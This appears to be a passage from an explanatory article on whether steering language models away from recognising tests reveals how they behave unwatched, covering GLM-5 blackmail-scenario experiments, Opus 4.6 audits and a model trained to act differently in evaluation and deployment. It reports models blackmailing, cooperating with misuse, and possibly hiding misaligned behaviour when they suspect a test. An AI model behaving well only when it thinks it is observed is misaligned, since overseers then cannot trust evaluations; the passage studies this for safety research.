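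A third possibility is that steering disturbs the model's behaviour directly, and that the change has little to do with evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Smith's largely AI-written news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (2026), describes how a team at the UK's AI Security Institute investigated this with GLM-5, a model whose weights are public. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, steering with a direction built from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as steering with one built to suppress evaluation awareness.

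This result makes such tests much harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that they measure only noise. Pushing GLM-5 towards "bottom shelf" typically produced blackmail. When pushed towards "top shelf", it said more often that it was being tested and didn't blackmail anyone. The shelf direction may therefore also have changed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which would mean it wasn't a neutral comparison. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under testing. A better comparison would use many unrelated directions, matched for how much they disturb the model in general, as in SteerCheck.

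With its limits stated, the Opus 4.6 result reads, "In Anthropic's automated audits, inhibiting Claude Opus 4.6's representations associated with being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, compared with the unsteered model. Results on other evaluations changed little. We don't know how much of the increase came from general disturbance to the model, or whether it would occur in real use." The table compares this claim with stronger ones.

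| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The audits may understate its willingness to help with misuse | Yes, as a possibility to investigate |
| It behaves well only because it suspects a test | No. The increases were modest and limited to some behaviours |
| It will help with misuse at the steered rate in real use | No. Steered audits aren't a sample of real use |
| It isn't hiding other misaligned behaviour | No. It may still have suspected a test |

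The last row matters most for safety, because a small change under steering can easily give false reassurance. Mowshowitz notes that steering reduced how often the model said it was being tested but had little effect on awareness it didn't express. If that awareness remained, the audits couldn't show how the model behaves without it.

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write Python code with type hints during evaluation and without them in deployment. They therefore knew how it should behave in deployment, and steering could produce that behaviour during an evaluation. This shows that steering can work when the behaviour that differs is a planted coding habit, but not that it works equally well for dispositions a model acquired in ordinary training.

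The effect also varies between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports steering several open models towards and away from awareness of being tested. The size and direction of the change in their behaviour depended on the model and the task, so a result for Opus 4.6 can't replace a test of its successor. Anthropic repeated the Opus 4.6 experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, cooperation with misuse rose again, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The repetition makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't rule out general disturbance, which could affect both models in the same way.

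For a release decision, the steering result is most useful as a reason to test further. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.
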